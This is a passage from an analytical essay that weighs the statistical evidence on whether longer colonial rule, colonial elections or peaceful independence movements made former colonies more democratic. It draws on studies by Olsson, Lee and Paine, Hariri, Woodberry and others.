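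Repression is another possible explanation for the main result, since people often took up arms after a colonial government had closed off peaceful opposition. Nationalists in Guinea-Bissau turned to guerrilla war after police killed striking dockworkers in 1959. *Critical Junctures and Political Development (2025)* examines the legacies of violent liberation struggles against settler rule in five Southern African countries. Settler governments may have damaged later democracy whatever methods their opponents used. Wantchékon and García-Ponce control for the share of each country's population with European ancestry in 2000, but many settlers had left decades earlier.

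The study's biggest limitation for Owen's argument is that it has no separate category for colonies with little protest of any kind. Botswana had no mass independence struggle, but the study counts it as an urban protest country because it had no insurgency. The study is therefore better evidence that guerrilla war harms later democracy than that protest helps it.

The timing also fits the study's argument poorly. Nkrumah in Ghana and Julius Nyerere in Tanzania are its leading examples of non-violent leadership, but both created one-party states within seven years of independence. The gap between the two groups of countries became statistically significant only in the 1990s. Wantchékon and García-Ponce think that the Cold War delayed it, because the superpowers had supported friendly dictators. This is plausible, but much else changed in Africa in the 1990s that could also explain the gap.

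### Purpose and effect

Much of Owen's evidence concerns why the British introduced elections, which does not settle what politicians gained from them. Owen partly concedes this, noting that nationalists could use an election to build mass support if officials had miscalculated. Before India's provincial elections of 1937, for example, the British widened the franchise partly to break up the Congress coalition, but Congress won nearly half of the seats. It formed governments in most of the provinces, and its ministers ran them for about two years.

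Well-meant colonial policies could still have bad effects. Some British officials may have sincerely wanted to protect Indian Muslims by giving them separate electorates, but these also rewarded politicians who appealed to only one religion. British India was partitioned along religious lines in 1947.

Colonial rulers' motives still matter for predicting what more years of their rule would have brought. A government that holds elections to strengthen its position has a reason to stop holding them when they threaten that position. In 1953 Britain suspended the constitution of British Guiana and removed its elected ministers after 133 days in office. Another decade under such a government might have included very little practice in democracy.

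To separate the effects of elections and protest, researchers need places that had plenty of one and little of the other. If elections mattered more, democracy should have lasted longer in places with many years of voting before independence and little protest than in places with large peaceful movements and late elections. If protest mattered more, the opposite should be true. Cross-country studies have tested the effect of colonial elections, but Wantchékon and García-Ponce control neither for those elections nor for the length of colonial rule. The countries with peaceful movements in their study may have done better because they had more practice in voting.

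Comparing districts within one country would help, because they share a colonizer and a later constitution. Researchers could ask whether Indian districts with early elected boards developed stronger local democracy than districts where Gandhi's campaigns drew the most support. But if Owen is right that the British used elections to manage unrest, many districts will have had both early boards and strong support for Gandhi. Individual politicians often took part in both elected government and protest. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, chaired the Allahabad municipal board in the 1920s between terms in prison for opposing British rule.

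Whether a colony could gain by waiting for independence depends partly on how people learn democracy. If they learn it from elections, waiting could help as long as the colonial government keeps holding them and lets the winners take office. If they learn it from peaceful protest, waiting could help only while the protest stays peaceful, which becomes less likely the longer the government refuses independence. Guinea-Bissau, Angola, Mozambique, Zimbabwe and Namibia all became independent after 1970, following guerrilla wars. Freedom House's 2025 report rated only one of them, Namibia, "free".

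## Whether longer-ruled colonies became more democratic

Huntington's suggestion that longer British rule made the difference can be tested by comparing how long colonies were ruled with their democracy ratings. The main tests came out in 1992, 2004 and 2009. In each, longer-ruled colonies did better in at least some comparisons, but their advantage varies widely and sometimes disappears.

### The choice of empires

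The political scientist Axel Hadenius made one of the first large comparisons in *Democracy and Development* (1992), which rated how democratic 132 developing countries were in 1988. He found that former British and French colonies tended to be more democratic the longer they had been ruled. This link disappeared when he added the colonies of other empires. It reappeared for some empires, but not all, once he controlled for other characteristics of the countries.

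Including Portugal's colonies in the comparison may hide a link between longer colonial rule and more democracy. By Olsson's dates, Portugal ruled Mozambique for 470 years and Angola for 399, and both were one-party states in 1988. Adding countries like these puts some of the least democratic governments in the group with the longest colonial rule.

For a similar reason, a link that is missing from a simple comparison can appear once researchers add controls. Suppose the colonies one empire held longest were also unusually poor, and that poverty makes democracy less likely. Their poverty could then hide any benefit of long rule until a researcher compared countries with similar incomes.

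These reversals are a good reason to doubt that foreign rule generally prepares people for democracy, though extra years may still have helped under some rulers. Hadenius's results also depend on how democratic countries were in a single year, 1988, just before a wave of multiparty elections in Africa. Benin, a former French colony, was a one-party state that year, but in 1991 its president lost a competitive election and left office.

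### How long democracies lasted

In *The Legacy of Western Overseas Colonialism on Democratic Survival* (2004), Michael Bernhard, Christopher Reenock and Timothy Nordstrom studied how long periods of democracy lasted between 1951 and 1995, rather than relying on a single year. Medical researchers use the same general method to study how long patients live after a treatment. With this method, a democracy that survived past the end of the data counts as having lasted at least that long.

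A coefficient of 0.0063 in this study means that each additional year of colonial rule goes with an increase of about 0.63 percent in a democracy's expected survival. These increases compound, so an additional century of rule goes with expected survival about 1.9 times as long (e^(0.0063 × 100)), or nineteen years instead of ten.

| Former colonies | Controls for income and social division | Coefficient per year of colonial rule | Expected survival after a further century of rule |
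|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 0.0063 | about 1.9 times as long |
| All | Yes | 0.0003 | about 1.03 times as long |
| British | No | 0.0127 | about 3.6 times as long |
| British | Yes | 0.0052 | about 1.7 times as long |

Across all colonies, the controls remove almost all of the advantage. The ten-year democracy would gain nine years without them but only about four months with them. In the British colonies, a substantial advantage remains, although the coefficient falls by more than half.

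The British figures are also imprecise, and they are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. If length of rule made no difference, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong up to one time in ten, and most researchers use a threshold of one in twenty. The British results are some evidence of a link, but they could be due to chance.

Compounding also produces very large effects over long periods. Britain ruled Jamaica for 239 years longer than Uganda. Taken literally, the British coefficient without controls implies that a Jamaican democracy would last about 21 times as long as a Ugandan one, while the coefficient with controls implies about 3.5 times. Neither number is very reliable for a single pair of countries, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on whether the controls belong in the calculation.

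Whether a study should control for income depends on why longer-ruled colonies were richer. Europeans may have held on to places with good harbours and fertile soil, which would have prospered under any government. Income would then be a confounder, and controlling for it would be right. But colonial governments may have made some colonies richer by building ports and schools, and the extra income may later have helped democracy survive. In that case, controlling for income removes part of the effect of longer colonial rule on democracy.

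Some evidence suggests that longer colonial rule raised incomes. Olsson cites the economist Robin Grier, who found faster recent growth in countries with longer colonial rule, and Feyrer and Sacerdote, who found higher incomes on islands that were ruled longer. But Olsson also cites research in which the link between income and democracy disappears when researchers follow changes within each country instead of comparing rich countries with poor ones. If higher income doesn't help democracy, longer colonial rule can't have promoted democracy by raising incomes.

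Social division raises the same difficulty, because colonial governments drew borders around rival peoples and brought in workers from other continents. In Fiji and Guyana, both British colonies, politics after independence largely divided the descendants of Indian labourers from other groups. Holding such divisions constant therefore leaves out some of the harm colonial rule did.

If income and social division are only partly results of colonial rule, the best estimate for all colonies probably lies between 1.03 (practically no benefit) and 1.9 (nearly double the survival time). The study therefore cannot show whether length of rule mattered much outside the British Empire.

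Like any survival study, this one leaves out countries that never became democratic, which could distort the results in either direction. Suppose ten colonies had long rule and all became democracies, six of which lasted, while ten others had short rule and only two became democracies, both of which lasted. Every democracy in the short-ruled group would have survived, even though the long-ruled group produced three times as many lasting democracies. The study would miss most of the benefit of long rule. It would also miss the harm if long rule had kept colonies from becoming democratic.

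The omission is large. In Anckar's count of 54 former British territories, 23 had always or almost always been non-democracies since 1972, and many of those 23 would have contributed little or no data to a study of how democracies survive. Owen describes the link between longer British rule and sustained democracy as statistically established. That seems too strong, because the results are significant only at the 10 percent level and come only from countries where democracy had already begun.

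### Olsson's curve

Olsson's comparison includes countries that never became democratic, because they can also be placed on the Polity scale. In his simplest model, which has a slope of 13 points a century, differences in length of rule account for about 26 percent of the variation in democracy among the 96 countries with scores. That is a lot for one historical fact, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

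A straight line does not fit these countries very well, however. Olsson therefore tried a curve, which can rise steeply at first and then flatten or fall. It accounts for about 34 percent of the variation. The formula is

predicted score = 17.92 + 0.428 × years − 0.00068 × years²

The second term raises the score with each year of rule, while the third lowers it at an increasing rate. Another century of rule raises the predicted score by about 29 points, from 38 to 67, for a colony ruled for 50 years, but by only about 2 points for one ruled for 250 years. The predicted score peaks at roughly 315 years of rule and then declines.

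The peak at 315 years is not evidence of an ideal length of foreign rule, because it depends on a few countries. Only 15 of the 96 countries had been colonies for longer, and three of them, Cuba, Angola and Malaysia, pull the curve down sharply. When Olsson left those three out, the peak moved to 365 years, with only five countries beyond it.

All three are also doubtful examples of the effects of very long rule. Cuba's one-party state dates from the revolution of 1959, more than sixty years after Spain left. Olsson counts Angola's colonial period from the founding of Luanda in 1576 and Malaysia's from the Portuguese capture of Malacca in 1511, but most people in the interior of both countries came under European government much later. Later starting dates would move both countries to the left on the graph and further weaken the evidence for a decline after three centuries.

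The evidence is stronger for the rising part of the curve. The rise remained when Olsson controlled for region, geography and the nationality of the last colonizer, and when he used a method that gives less weight to extreme cases. On average, longer-ruled colonies had higher democracy scores in 2002.

Length of rule was much less closely related to the rule of law than to democracy. On Olsson's 0 to 100 index of the rule of law, which covers 128 countries, an additional century of colonial rule is associated with a score only about 3 points higher, and length of rule accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation. Among countries with similar levels of democracy, even that small difference disappears. These figures give little support to the idea that long rule left behind secure property and orderly government even where it did not leave democracy.

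### Early and late colonies

Olsson argues that treating five centuries of colonization as a single experiment is misleading. In what he calls the mercantilist era, Spain and Portugal seized territory mainly for precious metals and trade, and the British and French later built plantation colonies in the Caribbean. Forced labour and slavery were central to these economies. In the imperialist era, which he dates from about 1750, European powers took most of South Asia and Africa. They founded 40 of the 143 colonies he studies in the two decades after 1880, 25 of them in Africa.

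When Olsson analysed separate groups of colonies, he got very different slopes. The table converts them into points per century.

| Colonies compared | Countries | Change in democracy score per further century of rule |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96 | +13 |
| African | 48 | +8 |
| Non-African | 48 | +16 |
| Colonized before 1750 | 36 | −6, not statistically significant |
| Colonized from 1750 | 60 | +16, not statistically significant |
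| Colonized after 1850 | 46 | +54 |

There is no sign that longer rule helped the early colonies. The estimate is slightly negative but too uncertain to show harm. Among those colonized after 1850, each extra decade of rule is associated with a gain of 5.4 points. This estimate is also quite uncertain, with a conventional margin of error of about 1.5 to 9 points a decade, but the whole range is above zero.

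Much of the overall slope of 13 points a century comes from comparing the Americas with Africa, and it does not fit either the early or the late colonies taken separately. Olsson's typical colony in the Americas began around 1525 and lasted 300 years, and his equation for early colonies predicts a score of about 85. His typical African colony began around 1890 and lasted about 75 years, and his equation for late colonies predicts about 46. A line joining these two points rises by about 17 points a century, even though longer rule brought no gain among the early colonies. The two regions differ in far more than how long Europeans ruled them. By 2002, for example, the typical country in the Americas had been independent for about 177 years, so it had had much longer than the typical African country to become a democracy by itself.

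This makes the result for late colonies especially important, because it compares countries with more similar histories. It also comes closest to answering whether a few more decades of rule would have helped. But it covers only periods of rule from 37 years in Bhutan to 115 in Djibouti, so it does not show the effect of centuries of rule. The upward trend could not continue in a straight line for that long, because a colony would reach the maximum score of 100 after about 175 years.

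The result also depends heavily on where the line between eras falls. Moving the starting point back from 1850 to 1750 adds only 14 countries but cuts the estimated gain from 5.4 points a decade to 1.6, which is no longer statistically significant. Some of the 14, such as Australia and India, were democracies in 2002, but others were not, despite long colonial rule. France ruled Algeria for 132 years by Olsson's dates, and Spain ruled Equatorial Guinea for 190.

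Olsson chose 1850 because better tropical medicine began to cut deaths among Europeans in the colonies around then, which mattered for his separate analysis of settler mortality. The annual death rate among French troops in Algeria, for example, fell from 81 per thousand in 1836–46 to 22 per thousand in 1859–67. It is less obvious why colonial rule should have begun to promote democracy at the same time.

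Olsson's explanation is that Europeans had changed. By the late nineteenth century they had been through the Enlightenment and the American and French revolutions, and Britain had banned its slave trade. Olsson suggests that colonies taken in this more enlightened age became open to Western political ideas. He thinks European rule ended too soon in Africa to create functioning states with accepted borders, and too soon in the Gulf to break down established habits of autocracy.

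Some of Olsson's cases fit this explanation poorly. Bahrain was a British protectorate from 1861 to 1971, longer than Europeans ruled most of Africa, and it remained an autocracy. Britain mostly left internal government to the ruling family, so the form of rule may matter more in Bahrain than the number of years. India is Olsson's main example of a country that benefited from long imperialist rule, but he dates its colonization from 1750, so it is not among the 46 countries that produce the steep slope.

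The explanation is also the same for all empires, and in his 2007 working paper Olsson thought there was no need to distinguish between them. Once he controlled for length of rule, democracy scores did not differ significantly between former British, French and Spanish colonies. He concluded that British colonies had stronger institutions mainly because Britain acquired most of them in the later era.

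The published version, *On the democratic legacy of colonialism* (Olsson 2009), again reported a strong positive effect of colonial duration on democracy, but this time traced it mainly to former British colonies and countries colonized in the imperialist era. The figures here for the curve and for each era come from the 2007 version.

The two versions may conflict less than they appear to. The working paper tested whether British colonies scored higher than others with equally long colonial rule, while the article found that extra years made more difference in British colonies. Both can be true if the long-ruled British colonies did unusually well and the briefly ruled ones unusually badly, so that the British average was ordinary.

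Huntington expected this result too, and it agrees with the larger British coefficients in the study by Bernhard, Reenock and Nordstrom. The two studies together make the British pattern more credible than either would alone, although they draw on many of the same countries and so are not fully independent tests. The pattern counts against the readiness premise in its general form. If extra years helped mainly under one colonizer, foreign rule in itself did not prepare people for democracy, and a French or Portuguese official could not have used the British record to justify staying longer.

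### The fading British advantage

Olsson's scores come from a single year, at least a generation after most colonies became independent. Lee and Paine (2019), in *British colonialism and democracy*, compared former British colonies with other countries over time. The former British colonies were considerably more democratic immediately after independence, but most of that advantage was gone after the Cold War.

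This timing is a problem for theories that credit a lasting British inheritance, such as a political culture of compromise or a superior legal system. Such an inheritance should still matter after thirty years, and might even matter more as people gained experience with it. Lee and Paine argue that neither British culture nor Britain's colonial institutions can explain an advantage that was large at first and then faded.

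In their own explanation, Britain required competitive elections before independence more consistently than other powers did, so its former colonies usually started out with elected governments. In many of them, however, society had changed too little to support democracy for long. Soldiers or ruling parties, such as Nkrumah's in Ghana, could overthrow the new system, and during the Cold War a superpower was often willing to back them.

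Countries that had started out less democratic than the British colonies then caught up with them, in many cases decades after any colonial official could have prepared them for democracy. After the Cold War, Western governments and international organizations put more pressure on dictatorships to hold elections, and many dictatorships that had grown out of colonial rule weakened. Benin's 1991 election was part of this change.

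Lee and Paine compare empires, so they do not test length of rule directly. The average British advantage could have disappeared while long-ruled British colonies stayed well ahead of briefly ruled ones. For example, Jamaica and Trinidad remained democratic throughout the period when Ghana and Uganda did not. Olsson found in 2009 that length of rule still mattered in former British colonies after the overall advantage had faded.

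But the fading does affect how to read the earlier studies. Most of the years that Bernhard, Reenock and Nordstrom examined were during the Cold War, when new democracies were in more danger than they were later. Their British coefficients may partly reflect which democracies could withstand those conditions. The same number of years of colonial rule might make less difference when foreign governments were more likely to punish a coup than to fund one.

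Lee and Paine later found that British colonies had more political pluralism than other powers' colonies only in certain periods, and that the difference shrank when other colonizers, particularly France, became more democratic at home. A year of British rule in 1900 could therefore be quite different from one in 1950.

In *Colonial Persistence*, Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025) review studies of how colonial rule affects former colonies today. They report measurable effects from colonial institutions, infrastructure, land policies, forced labour and education, but also find that many colonial interventions had no lasting effect. They add that researchers need to handle the limitations of the field's statistical tools more carefully. The review covers far more than democracy, so it cannot settle whether Olsson's slope would hold up with today's ratings, but it gives a further reason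 not to assume that a pattern from 2002 is permanent.

Lee and Paine have since proposed measuring preparation by exposure to democratic institutions. In *Postcolonial Persistence*, a chapter of their 2024 book, they conclude that colonies with long exposure usually became stable democracies. In these colonies, a non-white middle class had often pressed for elections and taken part in them for several decades before independence. By this measure Angola had very little preparation, although Olsson counts 399 years of colonial rule there.

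## Whether length of rule was the cause

If exposure to elections explains democracy better than years of foreign rule, length of rule may predict democracy only because it is correlated with something else. Europeans took some places early because ships could reach them easily or because nobody there could organize a defence, and they stayed late in others because their own people had settled there. Any of these reasons is a confounder if it also affects democracy, and could make longer-ruled colonies look better prepared even if the extra years had no effect.

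### Strong states before conquest

*The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (Hariri 2012) argues that old states outside Europe have tended to stay autocratic because they kept European influence out. It uses cases like the following to support this argument. Countries with strong governments were hard to conquer. Portugal lost its king and 8,000 soldiers in a single defeat in Morocco in 1578, and Ethiopia, an old kingdom, was the only African country strong enough to avoid becoming a colony. The Aztec empire, by contrast, was younger and had enemies nearby, and it lost its capital to fewer than 350 Spaniards and some 6,000 warriors from Tlaxcala.

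Hariri measured early statehood with an index that covers every half-century since the year 1. A country scores higher if it had a government above the level of the tribe, if local people ran that government, and if it controlled most of the territory inside today's borders. He stopped counting at 1500, before European conquest could affect the scores. The United States scores 0 and China 0.91.

Among 111 countries outside Europe, those with older states were less democratic between 1991 and 2007. A country with China's early history would score about 25 points lower on the 0 to 100 version of the Polity scale than one with the history of the United States. Hariri estimates that the same difference in history is also associated with 180 to 260 fewer years of colonial rule, counting countries that escaped colonization as having zero years.

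Early statehood could therefore create a misleading link between long colonial rule and democracy. Myanmar had an old monarchy, spent only 62 years as a British colony by Olsson's dates, and has been under military rule for most of the time since independence. If Hariri is right, the old monarchy was a bigger obstacle to democracy than the short colonial period, though someone who believes in long preparation might conclude that the British left too soon.

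Autocracy might also have helped old states survive, rather than a long state history leading to autocracy. Hariri therefore used the date when people in each country took up farming as an instrument for the length of its state history. Farming supported larger settled populations, which tended to form states sooner, and it began thousands of years before modern democracy. With a control for latitude, the estimated gap between a Chinese and an American state history grew from 28 points to 43 when he used this instrument.

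Farming may have affected democracy in other ways, though. People who had lived close to farm animals for millennia had more resistance to diseases such as smallpox, and Europeans found it easier to settle where people lacked this resistance. Olsson cites an estimate that Mexico's population fell from about 20 million in 1520 to 1.5 million in 1620. If disease determined where Europeans settled, the instrument would exaggerate the effect of early states. In almost all of his tests, Hariri found no significant separate link between farming and democracy, which partly eases this concern.

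India is the most important exception to Hariri's argument, since it had both an ancient civilization and a long-lived democracy. He explains that even the Mughal emperors never imposed a unified, centrally controlled state, which left Europeans room to manoeuvre. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that his index measures the age of governments better than their strength.

However, early statehood does not account for the link with length of rule. When Olsson added a measure of state history to his comparison of former colonies, older states scored much lower, but the estimated benefit of longer rule hardly changed. The test is imperfect because, as Hariri notes, Olsson's measure includes years after colonization began, so it partly records colonial rule itself. Still, early statehood seems to explain which countries avoided colonization more than why some colonies did better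 than others.

### Settlers and their legislatures

Hariri thinks European settlers brought representative institutions with them. He estimated their influence mainly from the share of people whose first language is European, and countries with a larger share were considerably more democratic. Many people in the Caribbean speak English without having English ancestors, but he got the same result using European ancestry. If Europeans also stayed longer in colonies where many of them lived, settlers rather than the length of rule could explain why longer-ruled colonies did better.

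Jack Paine doubts that settlers did much for democracy. In *Colonial Institutions and Democracy* (2018), he recorded which of 119 colonies had elected legislatures between 1600 and 1945. He classed a colony as a settler colony if Europeans ever made up more than 5 percent of its population. British settler colonies tended to have elected legislatures, but those of other empires did not. No other empire had any until the mid-nineteenth century, when French settlers began to gain some. Paine argues that settlers copied the government they had left behind, and that among the major colonizers only Britain had a strong tradition of representation.

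Settlers rarely opened these legislatures to everyone. Europeans became a majority in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but in most other settler colonies they were a landowning minority with much to lose from a wider vote. Between 1955 and 1970, a smaller percentage of people had the right to vote in Africa's settler colonies than in its other colonies. Like Jamaica's planters, settlers elsewhere in the nineteenth-century British Caribbean gave up their legislatures rather than share them with former slaves. Paine concludes that, apart from South Africa and the four countries with European majorities, former settler colonies either have not been democratic or became democratic for reasons unrelated to the settlers.

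Those four countries cannot explain the link between long rule and democracy. By Olsson's dates, Britain ruled New Zealand for 67 years and Australia for 113, well below the 204-year average for all colonies, yet both have perfect democracy scores.

The presence of settlers may even make long rule look less beneficial than it was. In Algeria and Zimbabwe, settlers resisted majority rule until guerrilla wars ended their control. Their resistance added to both countries' count of colonial years and made democracy less likely.

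### Protestant missions

Missionaries could also explain why some colonies became more democratic. Woodberry (2012), in *The Missionary Roots of Liberal Democracy*, argues that Protestants who set out to convert others were crucial to the spread of democracy around the world. They wanted everyone to read the Bible, so they set up schools and printing presses for ordinary people, and rival groups responded by founding their own. Missionaries who did not depend on state funding also campaigned against colonial abuses, at least when the abuses hindered conversions.

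In a manuscript of the same article, Woodberry (2011) compared 142 societies in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Before he took missions into account, former British colonies scored almost 14 points higher on a 100-point measure of democracy than the former colonies of Catholic powers. This advantage disappeared once he accounted for how long Protestant missions had been active, how many Protestant missionaries there were per 10,000 people in 1923, and what share of the population missionaries of any kind had reached by 1900. Catholic missions did not predict democracy, although disease and difficult terrain presumably affected where both Catholic and Protestant missionaries could go.

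Britain generally let Protestant missionaries work freely, while Catholic powers restricted them, so extra years of British rule may have helped mainly by giving missionaries more time. That would count in favour of colonial rule only if the missionaries would not have come otherwise, and in some places they arrived before any colonial government. Olsson dates the colonization of the Cook Islands and Niue from the arrival of British missionaries, so his totals for those islands count years of missions as years of rule.

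Woodberry's statistical results did not hold when Nikolova and Polansky (2021), in *Conversionary Protestants Do Not Cause Democracy*, repeated his analysis with 26 other measures of democracy and averaged them over a longer period. Woodberry had tried one alternative himself, the Polity score, and found the same pattern, but 26 measures are a much harder test. Nikolova and Polansky call his historical research exhaustive, so missionaries may well have spread schooling and printing even if the link with democracy is unreliable.

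His instruments are also doubtful. One of them is the share of a country covered by mountains, which he used to predict where Protestant missionaries went. Wantchékon and García-Ponce used mountains to predict where Africans fought guerrilla wars against colonial rule. If mountains affected democracy through both missions and guerrilla wars, neither study can use them to isolate the effect of just one.

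Woodberry's work on how Europeans chose their colonies has held up better. Britain and the Netherlands had better navies than their Catholic rivals, so they could take the territories they wanted most. His measures of how much colonizers valued a territory included how soon they colonized it after first sighting it and how often it changed hands. Some of these measures predicted later democracy. Woodberry therefore objects to research that treats the length of colonization as unrelated to what a place was like beforehand.

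### Islands and other geography

Europeans held many islands for a long time because their ships could reach and defend them. Islands might also be easier to govern democratically, since no neighbour can invade by land. Olsson compared 69 former colonies and found that islands scored about 30 points higher for democracy than other countries with the same length of colonial rule, area, latitude and settler mortality.

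Larger countries scored slightly higher in this comparison, mostly because of Australia, Canada and the United States, so small size did not help by itself. Anckar found that size mattered among former British territories, but his count included many tiny Caribbean and Pacific states that have no Polity score.

Controlling for whether a colony was an island does not remove the link between length of rule and democracy either. The table gives the predicted gain in democracy score for a colony ruled for 150 years instead of 50, calculated from Olsson's equations. Each row after the first holds a different set of characteristics constant.

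| What Olsson held constant | Countries | Approximate gain for an additional century |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 96 | 29 points |
| State history | 82 | 28 points |
| Island status, area and other geography | 69 | 32 points |
| Region, including the four British settler countries | 96 | 26 points |
| Last colonizer | 96 | 30 points |

The gain hardly changes, so none of these characteristics can explain most of it alone. But Olsson never held them all constant together, and he had no measure of missions. There are fewer than a hundred countries, so controlling for every plausible confounder would leave very little variation to compare. An island that Britain took early, with no strong state, many missionaries and a long tradition of elected assemblies, may owe its democracy to several of these things.

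### Length of rule and date of conquest

The way researchers count years of rule creates a harder problem. Colonies that became independent in the same year differ in length of rule only because Europeans took them at different times.

Most of the colonies that Europeans took after 1850 became independent within a few decades of each other, so the length of colonial rule depended largely on when it began. Olsson lists 60 of these colonies, of which 51 became independent between 1945 and 1980, including 14 in 1960 alone. Among those 14, his dates give Nigeria 109 years of colonial rule, Benin 97 and Niger 38, because colonization began in 1851, 1863 and 1922. Any link between long rule and democracy in this group is therefore equally a link between early colonization and democracy.

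Colonies conquered early differed in other ways too. Europeans usually started at the coast and moved inland, so the five landlocked countries among the fourteen are all in the shorter-ruled half. A coastline itself probably didn't make the longer-ruled colonies more democratic, since landlocked countries scored somewhat higher in both Olsson's and Woodberry's comparisons. But ports brought earlier trade, schools and contact with foreigners, any of which might have mattered more than the length of foreign rule.

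Olsson used the year of colonization as an instrument for length of rule. It accounts for about 88 percent of the variation in that length across his 96 countries. Using only the variation it predicted, he estimated a gain of 15.5 points per century of rule, close to the 13 points in his simplest model.

The instrument deals with his concern that a country's prospects for democracy might have affected when the colonizer left. Nothing about Trinidad in 2002 could have changed the year Spain took the island. But because the instrument is the date of conquest, it cannot separate the effect of that date from the effect of length of rule.

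Olsson's own theory also conflicts with this method. If colonies taken in the imperialist era benefited from more enlightened European ideas, the date of colonization affected democracy through those ideas as well as through length of rule, so it is not a valid instrument.

Separating the two would require colonies that Europeans took at the same time but that became independent at different times. Germany declared protectorates over Cameroon and Namibia in 1884, but Cameroon became independent in 1960 and Namibia in 1990. Namibia is now much more democratic than Cameroon. However, it spent the extra thirty years under South Africa's apartheid government and fought for independence during most of them, so they were not preparation in the usual sense.

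### Wind, income and growth

In their study of island incomes, Feyrer and Sacerdote used prevailing winds as an instrument for the length of colonial rule because the winds were unrelated to politics. Europeans tended to colonize islands earlier and rule them longer where the winds made them easier to reach by sail. The winds of 1600 have no obvious direct effect on a modern economy.

A study compared about 80 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, many of them parts of larger countries, such as Efate in Vanuatu. An additional century of colonial rule went with an income per person about 40 percent higher today. Olsson reports that the estimates were more or less the same whether or not the study used wind patterns as an instrumental variable for the length of colonial rule. This suggests that the result is not simply because Europeans held on to the islands with the best prospects.

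Years of rule after 1700 seem to have helped more than earlier ones. Feyrer and Sacerdote connect this to a change in what Europeans wanted from exploration. Spreading Christianity was an important motive for Ferdinand Magellan's voyage in 1519. James Cook, who sailed in the 1760s and 1770s, seemed driven more by scientific curiosity and had more respect for the people he met.

Wind is a better instrument than the date of colonization, but it has some of the same weaknesses. Europeans reached islands with favourable winds earlier, so those islands had a longer history of trade and migration as well as a longer period of foreign rule. Winds also shaped merchant shipping routes, and therefore which islands became ports or sugar plantations. Wind patterns are also correlated with differences in rainfall and storms, which can still affect an island's income.

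Olsson's list also includes 17 island territories that are still dependencies, among them Guam, Martinique and French Polynesia. People in Martinique are French citizens and can draw on France's public spending, so the island's income partly reflects French rule today rather than anything France did to prepare it for independence.

A territory can also be rich without being independent or democratic. The Cayman Islands, still a British territory, are rich largely because of offshore finance. Brunei was a British protectorate for 96 years by Olsson's dates and is rich because of oil and gas. It has not held a national legislative election since 1962, and its sultan rules by decree.

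Robin Grier's *Colonial Legacies and Economic Growth* (1999) compares 63 former colonies and finds that those ruled longer grew faster from 1961 to 1990. The same pattern appears within British and French Africa. Growth after independence is better evidence about preparation than income today, since a country could have been rich at independence and declined afterwards. But Grier did not study democracy, and faster growth could have kept a dictator in power.

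Grier also found that education levels at independence explained much of the gap in development between Britain's and France's former African colonies. Colonies ruled for longer tended to have more education, but Britain's colonies had more schooling even after she allowed for the length of rule. A government that wanted to prepare a colony could therefore have built schools faster instead of staying longer.

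### Countries that Europe never colonized

These comparisons of longer with shorter rule do not show what would have happened without colonial rule. Bernhard, Reenock and Nordstrom say their results cannot show that colonialism helped democracy. Feyrer and Sacerdote's study has the same limit, because every island in it was a colony at some point. Longer rule could have been better than shorter rule while both were worse than none. For example, a short period might have been long enough to destroy existing institutions but not to replace them.

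Of the 111 countries Hariri studied, 23 were never colonies of Western European powers, so his study provides some evidence on this. In 2007, the former colonies were 22 percentage points more likely to be democracies than these 23. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11 times in 100, or about 7 times in 100 in a larger sample.

The comparison is weak for other reasons as well. The old states strong enough to escape conquest might have remained autocratic whether or not Europeans had colonized them. Hariri's 23 countries also seem to include former Soviet republics such as Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which Russia ruled for about a century. They escaped Western European rule, but they are poor examples of what happens when a country governs itself.

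Woodberry's comparison is less favourable to colonial rule. Before he accounted for missions, countries that had never been colonies scored about the same on democracy as the former colonies of Catholic powers, and only the former colonies of Britain and a few other Protestant powers scored higher. If colonial rule in general had prepared countries for democracy, the former colonies of Spain, Portugal and France should also have scored higher than countries that had never been colonies.

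Countries that stayed independent also came under Western influence. Japan copied European parliaments in the late nineteenth century, and the United States imposed a democratic constitution after defeating it in 1945. The American occupation lasted less than seven years, and Japan has remained a democracy ever since. Japan had advantages that few colonies shared, including an experienced civil service, widespread literacy and a history of contested elections. Thailand also avoided colonization, but it has alternated between elected and military governments since the 1930s, and its most recent coup was in 2014.

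Korea is another hard case for any theory about the length of foreign rule. Japan governed the whole peninsula from 1910 to 1945, and both halves had belonged to the same kingdom before that. Neither the length of Japanese rule nor this earlier history can explain why South Korea has been a democracy since the late 1980s while North Korea is one of the world's most repressive dictatorships.

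## Elections before independence

In *Colonial Origins of Democracy and Dictatorship* (2024), Lee and Paine argue that a former colony's chances of democracy depended heavily on its experience of elections. They study 107 countries that became independent from a Western power. All but eight held at least one national election under colonial rule, so merely having held one cannot explain why only some became democracies. Lee and Paine look instead at when elections began, who could vote, how many seats voters filled and what the legislature could decide.

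Colonies with several decades of at least minimally competitive elections usually became lasting democracies. Where competitive elections came only shortly before independence, soldiers often seized power, or the first government kept holding elections but made sure it won. On the People Power Politics Podcast (2024), Lee said that he and Paine put the dividing line at about 15 years of minimal elections. An election held just before independence had "virtually no effect" in their sample.

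Fifteen years of elections is a short time compared with the 204 years that the average colony in Olsson's sample spent under foreign rule. A willing colonial power could have given any of its territories that much practice within a generation. When a people had no experience of elections after a century of foreign rule, it was usually because their rulers had not let them vote.

Lee also said that every country but one that stayed democratic for 20 years after independence had a high level of elections in the years before it. Botswana looks like an exception, since it held its first general election in 1965, only a year before independence. Lee, like Weiner, started with the countries that stayed democratic, so his figure doesn't measure how often colonial elections led to lasting democracy. He was less precise about that, saying that colonies with many elections had "relatively high democracy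 levels" afterwards, apart from "temporary issues" in a few places such as Fiji.

Fiji had coups in 1987, 2000 and 2006, although it had held elections since 1904. Indigenous Fijians, who later made up most of the army, could not vote in those elections until 1963, seven years before independence. A count of electoral years can therefore overstate how much practice at voting most people had.

### Who got elections first

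Whether a colony held elections depended first on the government in Europe. Countries with strong parliaments were more willing to allow colonial legislatures that resembled their own, though usually with far narrower voting rights. Authoritarian governments refused because they feared that elections would encourage demands for autonomy and give their opponents at home a precedent to cite.

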